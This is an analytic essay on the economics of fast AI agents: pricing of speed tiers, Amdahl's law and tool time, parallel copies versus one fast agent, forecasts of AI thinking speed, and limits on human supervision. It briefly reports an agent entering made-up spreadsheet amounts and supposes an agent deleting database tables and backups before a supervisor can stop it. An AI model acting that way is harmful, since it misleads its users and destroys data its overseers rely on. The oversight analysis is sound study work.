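Park (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Pro 3단계 개편 정리*, a post on a Korean developer forum, that the $500-a-month plan is the only individual ChatGPT plan with Ultrafast, the fastest tier. That plan includes 25 times the usage of the $20 plan, so usage per dollar is the same, but Ultrafast uses up the allowance faster. If Ultrafast used it up in proportion to the API price, someone who always used Ultrafast would get about four times as much work from the $500 plan as from the $20 plan at standard speed.

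Park also reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to the next plan down, at $200, on 10 September after a rush of customers for GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI reopened the plan at the end of the month, the plan included 10 times the usage of the $20 plan, down from 20 times. OpenAI raised the $20 plan's allowance at the same time, so the $200 plan's allowance fell by less than half.

Anthropic advises running long autonomous tasks at standard speed. OpenAI advises against using Fast mode for large batch jobs and recommends it for applications where users notice delays. Appwrite suggests paying for speed only when a person or a deadline is waiting.

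But both companies also market speed for agents. Anthropic lets customers choose fast mode for agents that it hosts, and OpenAI lists developer agents among the intended uses of Ultrafast. Some of OpenAI's own researchers start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. OpenAI expects Ultrafast to let them repeat this cycle several times in a working day. An overnight job can take one hour or eight without delaying anyone, but faster output becomes worth paying for when researchers are waiting to run another experiment the same day.

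## From faster tokens to faster work

An agent on Ultrafast can write up to eight times as fast as the same model at standard speed, but it rarely finishes a job in an eighth of the time, because its tests and web searches take as long as before, and so do the people who answer its questions. A customer who wants more work per hour can instead run several standard agents at once, which is far cheaper for many jobs.

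### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as that part takes up time. If generating tokens takes a share p of an agent's time and becomes k times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, 60 for generating tokens and 40 for running tools. A model that writes 14 times as fast, as GPT-5.6 Sol does on Cerebras chips, cuts the 60 minutes to 4.3. The tools still take 40 minutes, so the whole job takes 44.3 minutes, about 2.3 times as fast as before. Even an infinitely fast model would make the job only 2.5 times as fast.

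Tool time doesn't change the cost of each saved minute, though. Tools take the same time at either speed, so faster output saves as many seconds on a job with many slow tests as on a job with none. The break-even prices for waiting in the previous section therefore still apply.

### Where an agent's time goes

Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, timed five agent designs on tasks involving Wikipedia, online shopping, maths and programming (Kim, Shin and colleagues, *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, 2025). On average the model took 69.4% of the time and tools took 30.2%. The split depended heavily on the tool. A call to a local copy of a shopping site took about 20 milliseconds, but a call to Wikipedia took 1.2 seconds.

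Coding agents vary more. In the developers' sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, generation took 41.0% of the time agents spent on requests and tools took 59.8%, with a little overlap. The 4% of tool calls that lasted more than a minute made up 85% of tool time. The median request took 38 seconds and spent only 0.3 seconds on tools. A faster model would therefore make most requests feel quicker, even though it would save a smaller share of the total hours.

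When Yuan and colleagues ran the same Claude Code software with open models on benchmark tasks, generation took 71 to 98% of the time. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, because a developer's own project can take minutes to build and test.

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 software repairs and found that the model took only 40 to 45% of the time. Tools took 13 to 24%, and starting up the agent and its isolated workspace took the remaining 31 to 48%. Better engineering could probably remove much of that start-up time, which came mainly from preparing large file images. Once the agent was running, tools took between 0 and 86% of the time, depending on the task.

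Tools took 13 to 48% of the time in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), which compared several benchmarks and agent programs. The software that manages the agent took at most another 9%. The range was widest in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, where something other than the model took the most time, or close to it, in five of ten applications. The desktop took over 70% of the time for an agent that operates a desktop computer, and experiments took 90% for one that runs machine-learning experiments.

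The table applies Amdahl's law to some of these shares.

| Workload | Time spent generating | Speedup if writing is 2.5× as fast | Speedup at 14× | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models on benchmark tasks | 71–98% | 1.7–2.4× | 2.9–11× | 3.4–50× |
| Five agent designs, small model | 69% | 1.7× | 2.8× | 3.3× |
| Software repairs, including start-up | 40–45% | 1.3–1.4× | 1.6–1.7× | 1.7–1.8× |
| Developers' own coding sessions | 41% | 1.3× | 1.6× | 1.7× |
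| Machine-learning experiments | 10% | 1.06× | 1.10× | 1.11× |

Even these figures may overstate the speedup, because generation time usually includes the wait for the first token. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex waited 3.1 seconds per call for the first token. At its median speed of 61 tokens per second, the median output of 184 tokens takes another 3 seconds. If faster writing shortens only half of the generation time, a 14-fold increase in writing speed would make the developers' requests 1.2 times as fast.

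A whole session also includes time when the agent is waiting for the person. Across the developers' sessions, 92.3% of the time passed between the agent's last event and the person's next message, and generation took 3.3%. Many of those gaps are nights or weekends. If each gap is capped at an hour, waiting falls to 64.3% of the time and generation rises to 14.5%, so an infinitely fast model would shorten the average session by only about a seventh.

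### Tools built for people

At Nvidia's GTC 2026 conference, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean said developers rarely worry about how long a compiler takes to start, but such delays will slow down agents that work much faster than people. According to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*, Dean expects office software to need the same redesign that coding tools are already undergoing.

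Dean made the remark in a conversation with Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. Dean's estimate that an infinitely fast model would make agents only two to three times as fast is usually attributed to the same conversation, although Computer Weekly's report doesn't include the figure. The estimate implies that everything except generation takes a third to a half of the time, which is between the shares that Kim and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues measured. Dally expects fairly large models to reach 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per second. At 10,000, a model would write the median coding call of 214 tokens in about a fiftieth of a second, and tools and overhead would take up nearly all of the agent's time.

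On ordinary hardware, tools already take a measurably larger share of an agent's running time when the model runs faster. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025), moving one agent to a machine with a better GPU cut the model's share of the running time from about 88% to 77%. If the tools took equally long on both machines, the model became 2.2 times as fast and the whole agent 1.9 times as fast. Doubling the model's speed again would make the agent only 1.6 times as fast as it was on the second machine.

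OpenAI ran into the same problem in its own software. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes how the company prepared for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which writes nearly 1,000 tokens per second, compared with about 65 for earlier flagship models. Fixing one bug can take dozens of calls, and OpenAI's servers reprocessed the whole conversation for each one. If this added half a second to a 214-token call, it would account for 13% of the call's total time at 65 tokens per second and 70% at 1,000.

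The engineers replaced the separate calls with a lasting connection that keeps the conversation in memory, so the servers process only what is new. Together with other changes, this made agents up to 40% faster from start to finish. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports an 80% reduction in overhead for each exchange between the agent's computer and the servers.

Tools can get faster too, so the shares in the table could change. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) found that changing the processor's clock rate affected tool time more than any other change it tested, and that changing the memory delay had little effect. An operator who pays for fast tokens may therefore want to pay for fast ordinary processors as well. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, storing search results for reuse cut total search time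 by 19.3%.

### Agents and people against the clock

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's models with professionals from 44 occupations. On the 220 tasks analysed, experts needed an average of 404 minutes by their own estimates, which other experts checked. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, so it took about four and a half minutes.

That multiple is much larger than the gap in writing speed. At the 65 tokens per second that Yu and Nathan give for GPT-5, the model could write at most 17,500 tokens in the time it took. A person talking at an audiobook narrator's pace for 404 minutes would speak about 86,000. On these figures, GPT-5 wrote about 18 times as fast as a person speaks and used at most a fifth as many tokens as the person could have spoken. It may not have done the job as well, since expert graders who didn't know which work was whose preferred its result only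 39% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also calculated how long the job takes if an expert reviews the model's work and redoes it when it isn't good enough. Let M be the model's time, R the review time, H the expert's time for the task and w the share of the model's results that are good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Reviews took an average of 109 minutes, so for GPT-5 this comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The 90-fold advantage shrinks to 1.12-fold. The last column below assumes that the expert keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough.

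| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Model time alone | One attempt, then the expert | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o is the quickest model, finishing in just over a minute, but it saves the least time. Its results are so often unusable that an expert who tries it first ends up slower than without it. More serial speed would help very little. If GPT-5 took no time at all, the speedup with one attempt would rise only from 1.12 to 1.14, whereas raising its share of good results from 39% to 50% would bring the speedup to 1.28.

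OpenAI's later results fit this pattern. *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 did these tasks more than 11 times as fast as experts and matched or beat them in 70.9% of comparisons. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as experts. If review took as long as before and experts could use every output that matched or beat their own, one attempt by GPT-5.2 would make an expert about 1.5 times as fast. GPT-5.2 would then have saved more time than GPT-5, even though it took up to eight times as long per task.

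The calculation doesn't count the time somebody would spend reviewing a human expert's work, which makes the model look worse. But the model looks better because the calculation also leaves out the cost of disastrous mistakes, and because the tasks came with full instructions, whereas part of a real job is finding out what the client wants.

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) timed people directly. They hired three freelancers for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, recorded their screens, and gave the same tasks to four agents. On tasks that both the freelancers and the agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, so they were about 8.5 times as fast.

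Counting only those tasks avoids rewarding agents for giving up early, but it favours tasks that are easy for agents. The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than people's, and some failures were hard to spot. One agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it entered made-up but plausible amounts in a spreadsheet.

Some of the freelancers used AI themselves. Those who used it for individual steps worked 24.3% faster than those who worked without it, while those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and fix the results. Wang and colleagues caution that the slower group may also have been less skilled.

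METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a figure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how many hours people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It doesn't measure how fast the model works. A model with a ten-hour horizon might take twenty minutes or two days to finish a task that takes people ten hours.

### Six copies or one fast agent

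An agent that writes continuously at 50 tokens per second and $50 per million tokens produces 180,000 tokens an hour for $9. At six times the speed and six times the price per token, it produces 1.08 million tokens an hour for $324. Six standard agents produce the same number for $54, so if the work divides cleanly, running copies gives the same output per hour for a sixth of the price. In general, running one agent k times as fast at k times the price per token multiplies hourly spending by k², while running k copies multiplies it by k.

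Waiting for tools widens the gap between one fast agent and several standard ones. If generation takes 60% of the time, the fast agent finishes only twice as many jobs per hour as a standard one, so two standard agents would match it. Six standard agents finish six times as many jobs as one, because each waits only for its own tools.

Copies of an agent can also share the computer that runs the model. When Kim and colleagues ran many jobs at once instead of one after another, their system answered 25 times as many Wikipedia questions per second and completed 6.2 times as many shopping tasks, while each job took 2.1 times as long. The gain was larger for Wikipedia because its searches were slow. Waiting for them reduces the benefit of a faster model, but it leaves the GPU free to serve other agents.

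Each copy needs a workspace for its tools, and capacity for these workspaces can run out before capacity for the model does. Zheng and colleagues calculated that their 128-gigabyte test machine had enough memory for 32 to 64 coding agents at peak demand, with most of its processing power still unused.

When the copies have to share a single job, Amdahl's law applies to them too. If a share d of the job can be divided among n copies, the speedup is:

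1 / ((1 − d) + d/n)

This is the formula for a faster model with d in place of p. If we ignore coordination, **six copies finish sooner than one agent at six times the speed whenever the share of the job that can be divided is larger than the share spent generating tokens**. With the developers' 41% share for token generation, the fast agent is 1.5 times as fast as a standard one. Six copies on a job that is 80% divisible are 3 times as fast.

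Coordination reduces this advantage. Suppose each copy first spends a tenth of the original job's time reading the background, and combining the results takes another tenth. The six copies are only 1.9 times as fast as one agent, and they use about 1.7 times as many tokens. They are still faster than the fast agent and cost less than a third as much.

### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Kim and colleagues compared two agent designs and found that which was more efficient depended on the task. ReAct takes one step at a time and uses the result to choose the next. LLMCompiler plans its tool calls in advance and runs the independent ones at the same time. On Wikipedia questions that combine several facts, LLMCompiler was more accurate and more efficient, since an agent can look up two facts in either order or together. On shopping tasks, it made unnecessary calls and was less efficient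 than ReAct, because each click depends on the page the previous click opened.

A third design, LATS, tries several possible next steps in parallel and averaged 71 model calls per job. It was more accurate than the simpler designs but took longer, even after Kim and colleagues rewrote it to run its calls at the same time. Across all the designs, each further gain in accuracy took more computation than the last. The tests covered parallel calls within one agent, mostly with a small model and 50 questions per benchmark, so they are only modest evidence about large teams of agents.

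Today's coding agents rarely divide their work even at this level. In the developers' sessions, they made an average of 1.2 tool calls per model call.

Another way to use copies is to give them all the same job and take the first good result. Zheng and colleagues ran one repair task three times, and the agent took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, with a different solution each time. Starting all three together and stopping when the first one finished would have taken 222 seconds instead of an average of 294. That is 1.3 times as fast for 2.3 times the agent time, and it works only if a test can confirm that the first solution is correct. If generation takes 60% of the time, a fast mode that writes 2.5 times as fast at twice the price does better, making the whole job about 1.6 times as fast. Three runs of one task prove little, but running copies in parallel looks like a poor substitute for faster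 generation on work that can't be divided.

### Jobs worth the extra speed

Debugging is a good case for paying for serial speed. Suppose an agent needs 20 rounds to find a fault, writing 2,000 tokens and then running a ten-second test in each. Every round depends on the last test, so parallel copies of the agent can't start later rounds early. At 50 tokens per second, the job takes 1,000 seconds and the output costs $2. At 300 tokens per second and six times the price, it takes 333 seconds and the output costs $12. The extra $10 saves 11 minutes, so the threshold is again $54 an hour, excluding the cost of rereading a long history.

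If each test took ten minutes, the faster agent would still save 11 minutes for $10, but on a task that would otherwise take more than three and a half hours. A developer would have moved on to other work during the tests, so hardly anyone would be waiting for the agent to finish. Slow tools can therefore remove the reason to pay for speed without changing its price.

Long chains of reasoning with few tool calls, such as a mathematical proof, gain the most from faster tokens, because generation takes nearly all the time and each step builds on the one before. Updating hundreds of independent files is better split among many standard-speed agents, even when the work is urgent. Some emergencies call for both kinds of agent. During an outage, a dozen standard agents can search different logs at once while one fast agent runs a series of tests on the most likely cause.

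## Forecasts of fast and slow AI workers

Forecasts of how fast AI workers will think range from about human speed to a million times faster. They date from 2014 to 2025, and several describe simulated brains rather than language models. They differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how much it costs to make one mind faster and how much the extra speed is worth to whoever pays for it.

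### Simulated brains at a thousand times human speed

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) forecast an economy run by ems, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. He expected most working ems to think 1,000 times as fast as a person, give or take a factor of four.

The forecast assumes that an em's running cost per hour is proportional to its speed, so each thought costs the same at any speed. A brain's neurons are slow but work in parallel. A computer can therefore speed up an em by dividing the neurons among more processors, without running any processor above its cheapest clock rate.

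*Scales*, a chapter of the book, estimates how fast an em could run. Signals travel along neurons at 0.5 to 120 metres per second and along circuit boards at about half the speed of light, which is at least a million times as fast. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest transistors switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If simulating one reaction took 10,000 such switches in a row, an em could run about a million times as fast as a person. Working chips have clock cycles much longer than the time their transistors need to switch. At the A100's top clock rate, 10,000 cycles take 7 microseconds, which would reduce the speedup to about 2,800.

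If thoughts cost the same at any speed up to a million times human speed, cost can't explain why ems would settle at 1,000 times. Hanson instead cites the need to converse and the length of careers. Suppose a person takes a tenth of a second to react. An em at 1,000 times human speed takes a tenth of a millisecond, in which light travels 30 kilometres, so two such ems can talk without noticeable delay only if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. Ems much faster than this couldn't work with colleagues across a city. Hanson also expects the em economy to double every few weeks, so much slower ems would see their jobs change in mid-career. At 1,000 times human speed, a 50-year career takes 18 days. In another chapter, *Variations*, typical speeds slowly decline as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

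Slowing an em down also stops saving money once storage is the main cost, because its memories take up storage however slowly it runs. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Hanson's middle estimate for the speed at which this happens is one ten-billionth of human speed.

Language models don't fit the assumption that cost rises in proportion to speed. Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra costs six times as much per token for up to eight times the speed, so an hour of continuous output costs up to 48 times as much, compared with up to 8 times under Hanson's rule. Prices include profit, but chip time per token rises even more steeply on SemiAnalysis' throughput curve. For language models in 2026, extra speed adds little to the cost per token only up to somewhere around standard speed, which is roughly 14 times as fast as an audiobook narrator speaks. The estimates in *Scales*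 include signal travel time, but not the microseconds that GPUs need to start each exchange of data.

Energy makes up a smaller share of computing costs today than it would in the em economy. In *A Future Of Pipes*, Hanson (2013) expected reversible computers to take over after about 2035. At their cheapest speed, energy and cooling make up half the total cost of these computers. For Nvidia's Rubin chips, electricity and the data centre building together make up about 23% of the cost.

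### Cannell's case for many copies

Jacob Cannell reached a very different conclusion in *Brain Efficiency*, starting from the GPUs of 2021. One of those GPUs could do about as many operations per second as a brain, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold a brain-sized network. Running one such network would therefore take about 1,000 GPUs, but the same GPUs could run 1,000 copies of it at human speed, using about 1 kilowatt per copy.

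They couldn't run a single copy 1,000 times as fast, because moving the weights would take too much energy. Cannell estimates that reading a brain-sized set of weights from memory takes nearly 3 kilojoules. At 100 steps per second, that comes to 300 kilowatts, which 1,000 copies can share through batching. A single copy running 1,000 times as fast would need 300 megawatts just to read the weights.

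Hardware that stores its weights where it computes, as the brain does, avoids most of this cost. Cannell calculates that an artificial brain of that kind would use 10 watts at human speed and 10 kilowatts at 1,000 times human speed, at which point it would give off about as much heat per square centimetre as a GPU. The energy per thought is the same at both speeds, as in Hanson's rule. So the two forecasts differ mainly in the hardware the minds would run on.

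*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's view that moving data has to waste so much energy, and points out that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. That argument concerns future machines, but by Cannell's own figures a fast mind is expensive rather than impossible on present ones. At $80 per megawatt-hour, 300 megawatts costs $24,000 an hour, or $24 for each hour's worth of human thinking, which is less than many employers pay for an hour of a person's time.

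Memory bandwidth is a tighter limit. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so a network that exactly fills the memory of its GPUs can take only about 41 steps per second, however many GPUs it uses. *Brain Efficiency* says that a brain needs a dozen to a hundred steps for a complex mental task, and that a GPU would have to read the entire network for every step.

A language model needs only one pass per token, so at 41 passes per second it writes 11 times as fast as a narrator speaks. Current models are also far smaller than the brain in Cannell's forecast, which has about 200 trillion connections. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for each token.

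Cannell correctly predicted that operators would fill their hardware with many copies of one mind, which is how every large provider runs its models. But the argument that copies on GPUs would run at about human speed doesn't apply to language models.

### Speed superintelligence and a forecast for 2030

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, a simulated brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Bostrom based these speeds on what hardware might allow and did not work out which speeds an employer would pay for.

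Physics leaves a lot of room for faster AI. Sandberg (2018) describes a quantum limit on how quickly a system with a given amount of energy can change from one distinct state to another. For one electronvolt, the minimum is about a quadrillionth of a second, roughly 700,000 times shorter than one clock cycle of an A100 GPU. The essayist Gwern argues in *LLMs can be faster* that no law of nature requires a human-level AI to run at human speed, and gives the example of a virtual reality headset, which redraws a whole virtual world every 10 milliseconds.

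Models already read at something like the speeds Bostrom had in mind, though they write far more slowly. They can read this fast because a chip can process a whole prompt at once. An H100 running a model with 8 billion weights takes 1.6 seconds to do the weight calculations for a 100,000-token book. Attention more than doubles that time, but a person would need over five hours to read the book, so the model is still thousands of times as fast.

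Steinhardt's *What will GPT 2030 look like* gives a central forecast of roughly five times human speed for 2030. In April 2023, GPT-4 wrote 370 words per minute, about the same as the 380 that Steinhardt took as the speed of human thought. Larger models would lower that speed, and better chips and software would raise it, but Steinhardt was very unsure which effect would be larger. The forecast rests more on the commercial judgment that users would get little benefit from speeds much beyond that level.

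The last assumption fits a chatbot, whose user has to read the answer, better than it fits an agent. Nobody reads most of what an agent writes, and a faster agent can finish its job sooner.

The estimate of human thinking speed is also uncertain. The figure of 380 words per minute comes from a study by Korba, who found that people think in fragments. Expanded into full sentences, the same thoughts come to about 4,200 words per minute, or 93 tokens per second. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra at standard speed runs only 0.6 times as fast as a person thinks. The 4,200 figure probably overstates human speed, since people don't go through the expanded sentences word by word. But agents do write their reasoning out, so the 380 figure may overstate their lead.

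Steinhardt also estimated that the computing power used to train the 2030 model could do 1.8 million years of human-speed work. At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies would finish it in 2.4 months. An operator could instead run a fifth as many copies at 125 times human speed and get 360,000 years of work in three days. The faster option relies on the 2022 rule that k times the cost buys k² times the speed. In 2026, six times the price of GPT-6 Astra buys at most eight times the speed, compared with 36 times under that rule.

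### Copies against speed in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in 2025 about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that a concrete scenario gives people something to agree or disagree with. Its supplement on computing power, Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), is concrete enough to check step by step.

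Dean imagines a chip designed for running models, with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes at 4-bit precision. That leaves about 11 terabytes for KV caches, enough for 440 agents with 20,000 tokens of context each. Every pass reads 16 terabytes, so each agent gets 45 tokens per second. To run agents faster, OpenBrain could spread each copy of the model over ten chips and run only ten agents on it. Together, the chips read 5.3 terabytes per pass, so each agent gets about 1,350 tokens per second.

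The table shows both settings for 1,000 chips, together with the one Dean expects OpenBrain to choose in early 2027.

| Setting | Agents | Tokens/s per agent | Total tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most copies | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Expected choice, early 2027 | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million |
| Fastest | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

OpenBrain has about 4,000 of these chips for its AI researchers at that point, so it runs 300,000 AI researchers. For the last quarter of 2027, Dean expects 600,000 at 430 tokens per second, using a smaller model. The document's summary instead gives a million copies at 500 words per second. These choices assume a roughly even preference for copies and speed, an assumption Dean calls naive speculation.

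In this forecast, the expected choice is five times as fast as the setting with the most copies, but produces only 13% fewer tokens. On SemiAnalysis' curve for real GPUs, a fivefold increase in speed would cut throughput by about 90%. The difference comes largely from communication, which Dean left out of the detailed calculation, believing it wouldn't change the curves much.

Dean assumes 250 layers, so at the fastest setting, 1,350 tokens per second, the chips have 3 microseconds for each layer. One exchange between H100s takes at least 6.8 microseconds. At 230 tokens per second, the chips have 17 microseconds per layer, just enough for two exchanges. Agents could probably run at the speed Dean expects, but only with a larger cut in the number of copies.

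Dean also assumes a context of 20,000 tokens, which is short for an agent. The median call in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions had 119,000. But Dean allows each agent 25 gigabytes of cache, which is more than some recent models need for 119,000 tokens, so the two errors roughly cancel.

### Which speeds models had reached by December 2026

The next table converts the forecasts into tokens per second. Hanson's and Bostrom's multiples use an audiobook narrator's 3.6 tokens per second as the human rate, and Steinhardt's use 8.3.

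| Forecast | Multiple of human speed | Tokens/s | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What will GPT 2030 look like*, ordinary speed | 5× (range 0.5–20×) | 42 (4–170) | Yes, by GPT-6 Astra at standard speed (54) |
| Dean, early 2027 | About 20× | 230 | Yes, by Ultrafast mode |
| Dean, late 2027 | – | 430 | Yes, at about the top speed of Ultrafast for GPT-6 Astra |
| *What will GPT 2030 look like*, at extra cost | 125× | 1,040 | Nearly, by Xiaomi's trillion-weight model (1,000) |
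| Hanson, typical em | 1,000× (250–4,000×) | 3,600 (900–14,000) | Only by small models, such as Gemma 4 31B on Groq chips (3,400) |
| Bostrom, thesis in an afternoon | 10,000× | 36,000 | No |
| *Scales*, upper end of proportional cost | 1,000,000× | 3.6 million | No |

Steinhardt's central forecast came true more than three years early. The speeds Dean expected for 2027 are also already on sale, but Dean expected AI researchers to run at them routinely, and most agents probably still run at about 50 tokens per second. The leading companies don't publish how many agents they run at each speed, so the forecasts of the number of copies are much harder to check.

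Hanson's forecast of typical speeds applies only to an economy of ems, so evidence from 2026 can't refute it. Chips running small models can generate text as fast as a typical em would speak, but this doesn't show whether a mind as capable as a person could run that fast at a reasonable cost.

### Competition and the cheapest speed

Where customers mostly compare prices, competition favours the cheapest speed. Hanson expects competition to push em wages down to within about a factor of four of hardware costs, which leaves little money for unnecessary speed. He made a similar argument in *Henson On Ems* against the idea that ems would run as fast as possible to impress potential partners. Few could afford to run a million times as fast, because it should cost a million times as much.

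A race can push operators toward faster agents instead. Suppose two firms compete for a $1 million contract that goes to whoever finishes first, and fast agents cost an extra $100,000. At equal speeds, each firm has an even chance, and if only one pays for speed, it wins. Paying therefore raises a firm's expected revenue by $500,000, whatever its rival does. Both firms pay, spending $200,000 in total, and their chances are still even. The customer gets the work sooner, though they may not have needed the extra speed.

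*Fast Em Bosses*, another of Hanson's posts, gives seven reasons to run ems faster or slower. For example, a faster em has an advantage in races and can out-think the other side in a negotiation. An em that manages a machine has to react as quickly as the machine can move, but gains little from reacting faster. Ems that often talk to one another need similar speeds, so Hanson expects speeds to clump at a few common levels.

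Of the reasons to use fast workers, coordination is the most relevant to today's agents. Two workers with related tasks have to keep each other informed, whereas one worker at twice the speed can do both tasks and remember everything. Hanson suggests that a single very fast em might write an entire complicated software project, or fill the top thousand management jobs in a large organisation. With language models, a firm might pay for one fast agent to plan the work and many standard ones to carry it out. Six standard agents usually beat one agent at six times the speed, but the fast agent may do better if the six would spend much of their time explaining things to one another.

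### Why AI labs may choose differently

AI labs have more to gain from working faster than most businesses do. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rivals are only three to nine months behind, so a difference of a few months could double its lead or erase it. If faster research produces better AI researchers, an early gain in speed makes later work faster too. An insurance company that uses agents to process claims has no comparable reason to hurry.

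Labs running their own agents also pay for chip time rather than list prices. In the earlier example, a million tokens cost a provider $5 to produce at standard speed and $19 at 2.5 times that speed, and standard tokens sold for $50. If the lab has idle chips, the faster speed is worthwhile once an hour of waiting costs more than about $4, compared with $15 for an outside customer. If the lab has to turn away customers to run its agents, a million tokens costs it $190 in lost sales at the faster speed and $50 at standard speed, and the threshold rises to $42 an hour.

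Placing a much higher value on time raises the optimal speed only moderately. With the cost curve used earlier, a lab that values an hour 100 times as highly as another business does would run its agents about 6.5 times as fast. If the other business runs its agents at 50 tokens per second, the lab would run its own at about 330, close to what Ultrafast already provides.

Experiments limit the gain further, since they can take up 90% of a research agent's time. Dean expects OpenBrain to devote 35% of its computing power to experiments by the end of 2027 and only 6% to running AI researchers, because more researchers would have too few experiments to run. On SemiAnalysis' curve, making those researchers write 2.5 times as fast would raise their share from 6% to 23%, and much of the extra computing power might have to come from their experiments. Dean expects labs to favour speed slightly more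 in 2028, when each additional copy adds less.

For some work inside a lab, though, speed is worth almost any price. If a fault stops a training run on 100,000 H100s, the idle chips cost $200,000 an hour at $2 per chip-hour, so an agent that finds the fault ten minutes sooner saves about $33,000.

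## Human oversight of fast agents and of many slow ones

A person who supervises agents has to check what they produce and stop them in time when they go wrong. How hard it is to stop an agent in time depends mainly on its speed. The amount to check depends on the agents' total output, so running more agents at a lower speed doesn't reduce it.

### The same output at two speeds

One agent running at 300 tokens per second writes 1.08 million tokens an hour, the same as six agents running at 50 tokens per second each. A person reading silently at the average speed of 5.3 tokens per second would need about 57 hours to read that much.

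Suppose the supervisor takes a minute to notice a mistake and stop the agent. In that minute, the fast agent generates 18,000 tokens, as do the slow agents combined. If a step consists of 200 tokens of reasoning and commands, and tools respond instantly, the fast agent takes 90 steps, each building on the ones before, while each slow agent takes 15.

The length of the chain matters because a mistake spoils the steps that depend on it. An agent that confuses a company's live database with a test copy might delete a few tables in 15 steps. In 90 steps, it could also rewrite the programs that use those tables and delete the backups. If only one of the six slow agents makes the mistake, the other five keep doing useful work. If all six receive the same faulty instruction, they take 90 wrong steps between them, but no chain is longer than 15 steps.

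Tools narrow the difference. The table adds two seconds of tool time to every step.

| | One agent at 300 tokens/s | Six agents at 50 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 2.7 s | 6 s |
| Steps per chain in one minute | 22 | 10 |
| Total steps in one minute | 22 | 60 |
| Tokens written per hour | 270,000 | 720,000 |
| Time to read an hour's output | 14 hours | 38 hours |

The six slow agents now get 2.7 times as much done, so they also leave 2.7 times as much to check.

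Slower agents are easier to stop only while one person has few of them to watch. If the supervisor looks at each of six slow agents for ten seconds in turn, a mistake goes unseen for an average of 21 seconds before the minute's delay begins. A slow agent takes 13 or 14 steps in those 81 seconds, which is still fewer than the fast agent's 22. With 17 slow agents, the wait for the supervisor's next look cancels the advantage, and with 60, a faulty agent takes about 58 steps before the supervisor stops it.

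Even 50 tokens per second is too fast for a person to check every step. If 40 of a step's 200 tokens are the command, a person needs 7.5 seconds just to read it, but the agent finishes a step every 6 seconds.

A minute may be less time to react than it seems, because people are slow to take over from a machine even when the task is familiar. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control from an automated car when asked to do so without an emergency. Unlike a driver, who already knows what a road looks like, someone who returns to an agent first has to work out what it has been doing.

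### How many agents one person can supervise

Engineers met the same problem with robots and drones. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, estimated how many robots one person can run by dividing the time a robot stays usefully active by the time it needs a person's attention during that period. If an agent works alone for 45 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, it is active for 75 seconds in total, so one person can keep 75 / 30 = 2.5 agents busy.

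If a faster model cuts the 45 seconds to 15, the number falls to (15 + 30) / 30 = 1.5. The person handles 120 requests an hour in both cases, because each takes 30 seconds. A faster model therefore reduces how many agents it takes to fill a supervisor's day, without changing how much work the supervisor can properly review.

The formula overestimates how many machines one person can supervise, because several machines can need help at once. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added to the formula the time that simulated drones spend waiting for their operator. This cut the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%. Drones waited mostly because operators had lost track of the situation and didn't realise that a drone needed them. In a highly automated system, where operators stepped in only for exceptions, the estimate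 still fell by 36%.

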